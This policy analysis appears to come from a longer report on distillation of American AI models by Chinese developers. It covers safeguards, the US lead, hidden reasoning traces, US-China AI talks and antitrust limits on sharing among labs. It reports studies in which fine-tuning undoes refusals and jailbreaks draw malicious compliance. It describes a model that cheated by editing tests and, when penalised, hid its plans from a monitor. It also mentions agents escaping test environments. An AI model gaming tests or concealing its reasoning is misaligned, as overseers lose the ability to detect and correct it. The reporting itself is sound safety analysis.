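Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it published no test of such a model. The best evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They took a small Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on harmless data. After training on one of their datasets, the OpenAI answers used to train Stanford's Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 16% of the researchers' dangerous requests, up from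 0.3%. Distillation therefore unintentionally weakened the safeguards the model already had.

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student could acquire a teacher's preferences and harmful tendencies from lists of numbers the teacher generated. This worked only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. Kimi and Claude did not, so Kimi is unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way.

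Tests of Chinese models generally found weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This does not show that distillation was the cause, because developers that never distil can also neglect safeguards. When researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models in January 2025, R1 refused none, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which is American, refused only 4%.

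Anthropic's claim is therefore probably right, but the developer of the student model can add its own safeguards. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement.

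Leaving the material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because people who download the weights can undo refusals with a little extra training but have to supply missing knowledge themselves. But the result shows that it achieved little, since general programming skill apparently gave the model most of its ability to hack. Few American laboratories would be comfortable with an open-weight model that scored 81%.

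Whether a model's weights are public matters more for safeguards than whether it was trained by distillation. Users could remove refusals as easily from an American open-weight model trained without distillation as from a distilled one, and a Chinese model that runs only on its developer's computers can have filters that users can't remove. A government worried about safeguards should therefore care mainly about how capable an open-weight model is, and much less about how it was trained. Restricting distillation helps to the extent that it makes open-weight models less capable.

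Anthropic and Just Security also warn that distilled capabilities will reach the Chinese military and intelligence services. Safeguards hardly matter in that case, because a military that wanted a model for hacking would train it not to refuse. The warning is therefore more an argument for keeping a lead over China in AI than for preserving safeguards.

### What a lead buys

The evidence that restricting distillation preserves a lead is moderately good. Safeguards reportedly delayed Z.AI and Moonshot, and Chinese developers with less computing power can save compute early on by training on answers from American models. But they can also distill from other models, and open-weight models stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier for years while distillation was easy.

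American officials have been inconsistent about how much distillation threatens the American lead in AI. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of ..." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day the intelligence agencies issued their advisory about Chinese distillation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If he is right, stopping distillation would not obviously protect that lead. In November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true if distillation lets Chinese developers come close without overtaking, since a close follower's models can still be used in attacks.

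It is less clear that anyone would use the lead to be careful. The most concrete proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposes that a laboratory with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

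By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model 64 days after that model's release, so a 60-to-90-day wait would use up about the whole lead. If the true lag is four to eight months, which seems more likely, between one and six months would remain. A laboratory's unreleased models extend its lead further. The loss of lead under Amodei's proposal is therefore tolerable, but it would be much less so if the wait were repeated for every new model and Chinese developers did not slow down as well.

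Whether Chinese developers would slow down during an American pause depends on how much they copy. A developer that relies heavily on Claude's answers can't learn from a model that Anthropic hasn't released, so it would catch up with the last released model and then find further progress harder. A developer that relies mostly on its own research would carry on as before, but stopping distillation would not have slowed it much either. So the more Chinese developers depend on distillation, the less dangerous an American pause becomes. This weakens the argument that laboratories need to stop distillation before they can be cautious, though a copy of the last released model could still do harm in the meantime.

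When Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. But the laboratories' closest competitors are mostly American. If OpenAI fears that Anthropic will release a better model next month, it will hurry whether or not Moonshot is half a year behind. Unlike a ban on distillation, Amodei's rules would deal with that problem, because they would bind every American laboratory.

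### Pushing China towards independence

Fudan University's article predicts that American measures will raise Chinese developers' costs in the short term and leave them short of good synthetic data. It argues that in the long term the measures will force large developers to do more fundamental research of their own. Asia Times found much the same view in Chinese state media and commentary in July.

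Scarcity sometimes leads people to invent substitutes, as with chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Bessent said in November that they were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop Chinese chips, which he thought were many years behind. But the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry before the United States restricted anything, so the restrictions explain only part of this effort. Copying can also lead to research, as it did for American chemical companies after the First World War, so stopping distillation might slow Chinese research as well as redirect it.

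Chinese models would not obviously become more dangerous if their developers stopped relying on American ones, since hired Chinese experts could supply much the same training examples as Claude does. But the United States would lose information. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see from the requests which abilities the company wanted. Anthropic described this as unprecedented visibility into how such a campaign unfolds. Shutting out Chinese developers completely would remove one of the few ways American laboratories, and the officials they talk to, learn what those developers are working on.

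That would matter less if the two governments exchanged test results, which would be more informative than suspicious accounts. Without those results, an American official would have to guess how capable the next Chinese model would be, and would probably overestimate it. The fear of falling behind would then make American laboratories less willing to wait.

### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

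Some of the laboratories' defences against distillation, such as hiding reasoning traces, reduce what outsiders can learn about American models. The reasoning trace is often the clearest evidence of what a model is trying to do. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the reasoning traces, and 60% when it saw only the actions and final answers.

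A laboratory that shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning can still read the full trace, so its own monitoring is unaffected. Academic researchers, foreign testing institutes and companies that build products on the model lose this better source of evidence and have to trust the laboratory to look for misbehaviour and report what it finds. This would be a particular problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because a Chinese tester who saw only summaries might reasonably suspect that they left out the incriminating parts.

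Hiding the traces can also help safety. If customers could read them, a laboratory would be tempted to train the model to write traces that looked polite and sensible. Baker's group found that when they penalised a model for openly planning to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave a similar reason for not showing the full traces, along with competitive advantage. Because distillation was only one reason for hiding the traces, laboratories might keep them hidden even if that threat disappeared.

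The Chinese open-weight models are easier to inspect in this respect. Anyone can run R1 or Kimi on their own computer and read everything the model writes. They can also examine the model's parameters, which Claude's customers cannot do.

The laboratories could keep most of the protection against distillation and lose much less scrutiny by showing full traces to a limited group of approved testers, who would promise not to train on them. A tester needs far fewer traces than a distiller wants, although the Stanford experiment suggests that even a small leak might be useful to a distiller. The loss of scrutiny is perhaps the easiest of the drawbacks of restriction to fix, since doing so requires no agreement with Beijing. A laboratory that refused to give testers this access would be hard to believe when it said it hid the traces for safety.

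### A year of summits and accusations

The most direct test of whether restrictions damage cooperation came in 2026, when the American government accused, sanctioned and negotiated with China at the same time.

| Month | Accusations and restrictions | Talks on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an AI dialogue |
| July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable | Officials plan AI talks for September |
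| September | Three agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Officials hold talks; the leaders agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| October | Sanctions over stolen Google secrets | China urges the United States to make good use of the dialogue |
| November | New limits on renting chips abroad | The leaders agree to keep humans involved in major military decisions |

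The American advisory came out on 8 September, a little over two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, but added that the two countries were major AI powers and should cooperate more. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not answer any of the specific allegations against the six companies.

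The Commerce Ministry was blunter than it would be in its October statement. *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also used and said the accusations had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that it also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. The ministry did not threaten to respond to the accusation itself.

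The talks went ahead, and by 26 September the US and Chinese governments had announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI because Trump preferred it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The leaders also extended their trade truce, which now expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

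The Commerce Department announced the new chip rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to take major military action on its own. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement seems to extend that one. Bessent added that competition between the two countries would not affect the new agreement.

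The two governments kept talking despite public accusations, and their leaders still agreed on something three days after one new restriction on chips. That counts against a strong version of the opposing argument, in which any pressure over distillation makes cooperation impossible. Indonesia, by contrast, stopped sharing its samples when it felt cheated.

The sequence doesn't show that the accusations did no harm, because officials had planned the September talks before the advisory existed. Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* dates the agreement to hold a dialogue to May, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) shows that officials were working on the dates in July. Cancelling a state visit over an advisory would have been an extreme reaction.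 Any effect was more likely to be on what the two sides were willing to promise when they met, and outsiders don't know what they would have promised otherwise.

The American government also held back the measures most likely to provoke a reaction. It put off blacklisting DeepSeek and, by early December, had penalised no Chinese developer for distillation. The record is therefore mostly about accusations, and it is unclear how Beijing would respond if the United States blocked Moonshot's property, though the Commerce Ministry's warning suggests a worse reaction. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to test the truce.

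The agreements the two countries have made so far also require little of them. Neither has to let anyone inspect a model or give up an ability it wanted. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This reluctance comes from the US government and has little to do with distillation. The government would probably still refuse a binding agreement if it lost all interest in distillation.

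The word "incident" is undefined, and American officials describe large-scale distillation as a threat to national security, so they could report a new campaign against Claude through the channel. China would then receive a commercial complaint on a line meant for emergencies. If the next message were about an AI agent attacking a power company, officials who had become used to ignoring complaints might be slower to act on it. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a list of incidents that excludes distillation and having trade officials handle those complaints.

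### Sharing warnings among the laboratories

American laboratories have found it easier to coordinate with each other against distillation than with Chinese developers on anything. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry group, in 2023 to promote safety research and good practice. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using it to share information about Chinese distillation. According to Fudan University's article, this role was not part of the Forum's stated agenda.

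The companies have good reasons to share information about distillation. A reseller that Anthropic bans can move its customers to OpenAI, and one laboratory may recognise distillation in a pattern of requests that looks innocent to another. But Just Security, citing Bloomberg, says that sharing has remained limited because the companies are unsure what American antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other.

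Laboratories cannot be sure which kinds of cooperation a court would allow. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A laboratory that tells its rivals about a set of fraudulent accounts, or the technique behind them, is very likely safe, because honest customers lose nothing. An agreement among laboratories to refuse a particular customer could look like a group boycott, which courts treat much more harshly. Exchanging prices or release plans would be riskier still. Just Security argues that narrow sharing would survive a challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down as long as they have to examine each case separately.

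Cybersecurity companies had the same worry about antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that antitrust law should not be a barrier to sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's writer works, has asked the agencies for a similar statement covering distillation and other AI security risks. The article recommends that Congress then add an exemption, either in H.R. 8283 or when it renews the 2015 law, which was due to expire at the end of September 2026.

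A clear exemption would help safety as well as the companies' profits if it covered warnings about dangerous behaviour, such as an agent trying to escape from its test environment. A laboratory that learns about such a failure from a competitor can look for it in its own models before anyone is hurt. The exemption should be narrow, though, because a law that let the largest laboratories jointly decide who counts as a distiller would also let them exclude small competitors. An American start-up wrongly labelled a distiller would struggle to buy access from anyone.

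The Forum's new role also makes it a less plausible place for cooperation with China. No Chinese laboratory belongs to it, and one is unlikely to join a group that meets to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. If Google discovered that a common training method made agents deceive their supervisors, Moonshot would need the warning as much as OpenAI would. The Forum could use different staff and recipient lists for safety warnings and for detecting distillation, so that it could send such a warning to a Chinese developer without sharing the information it uses to catch distillers.
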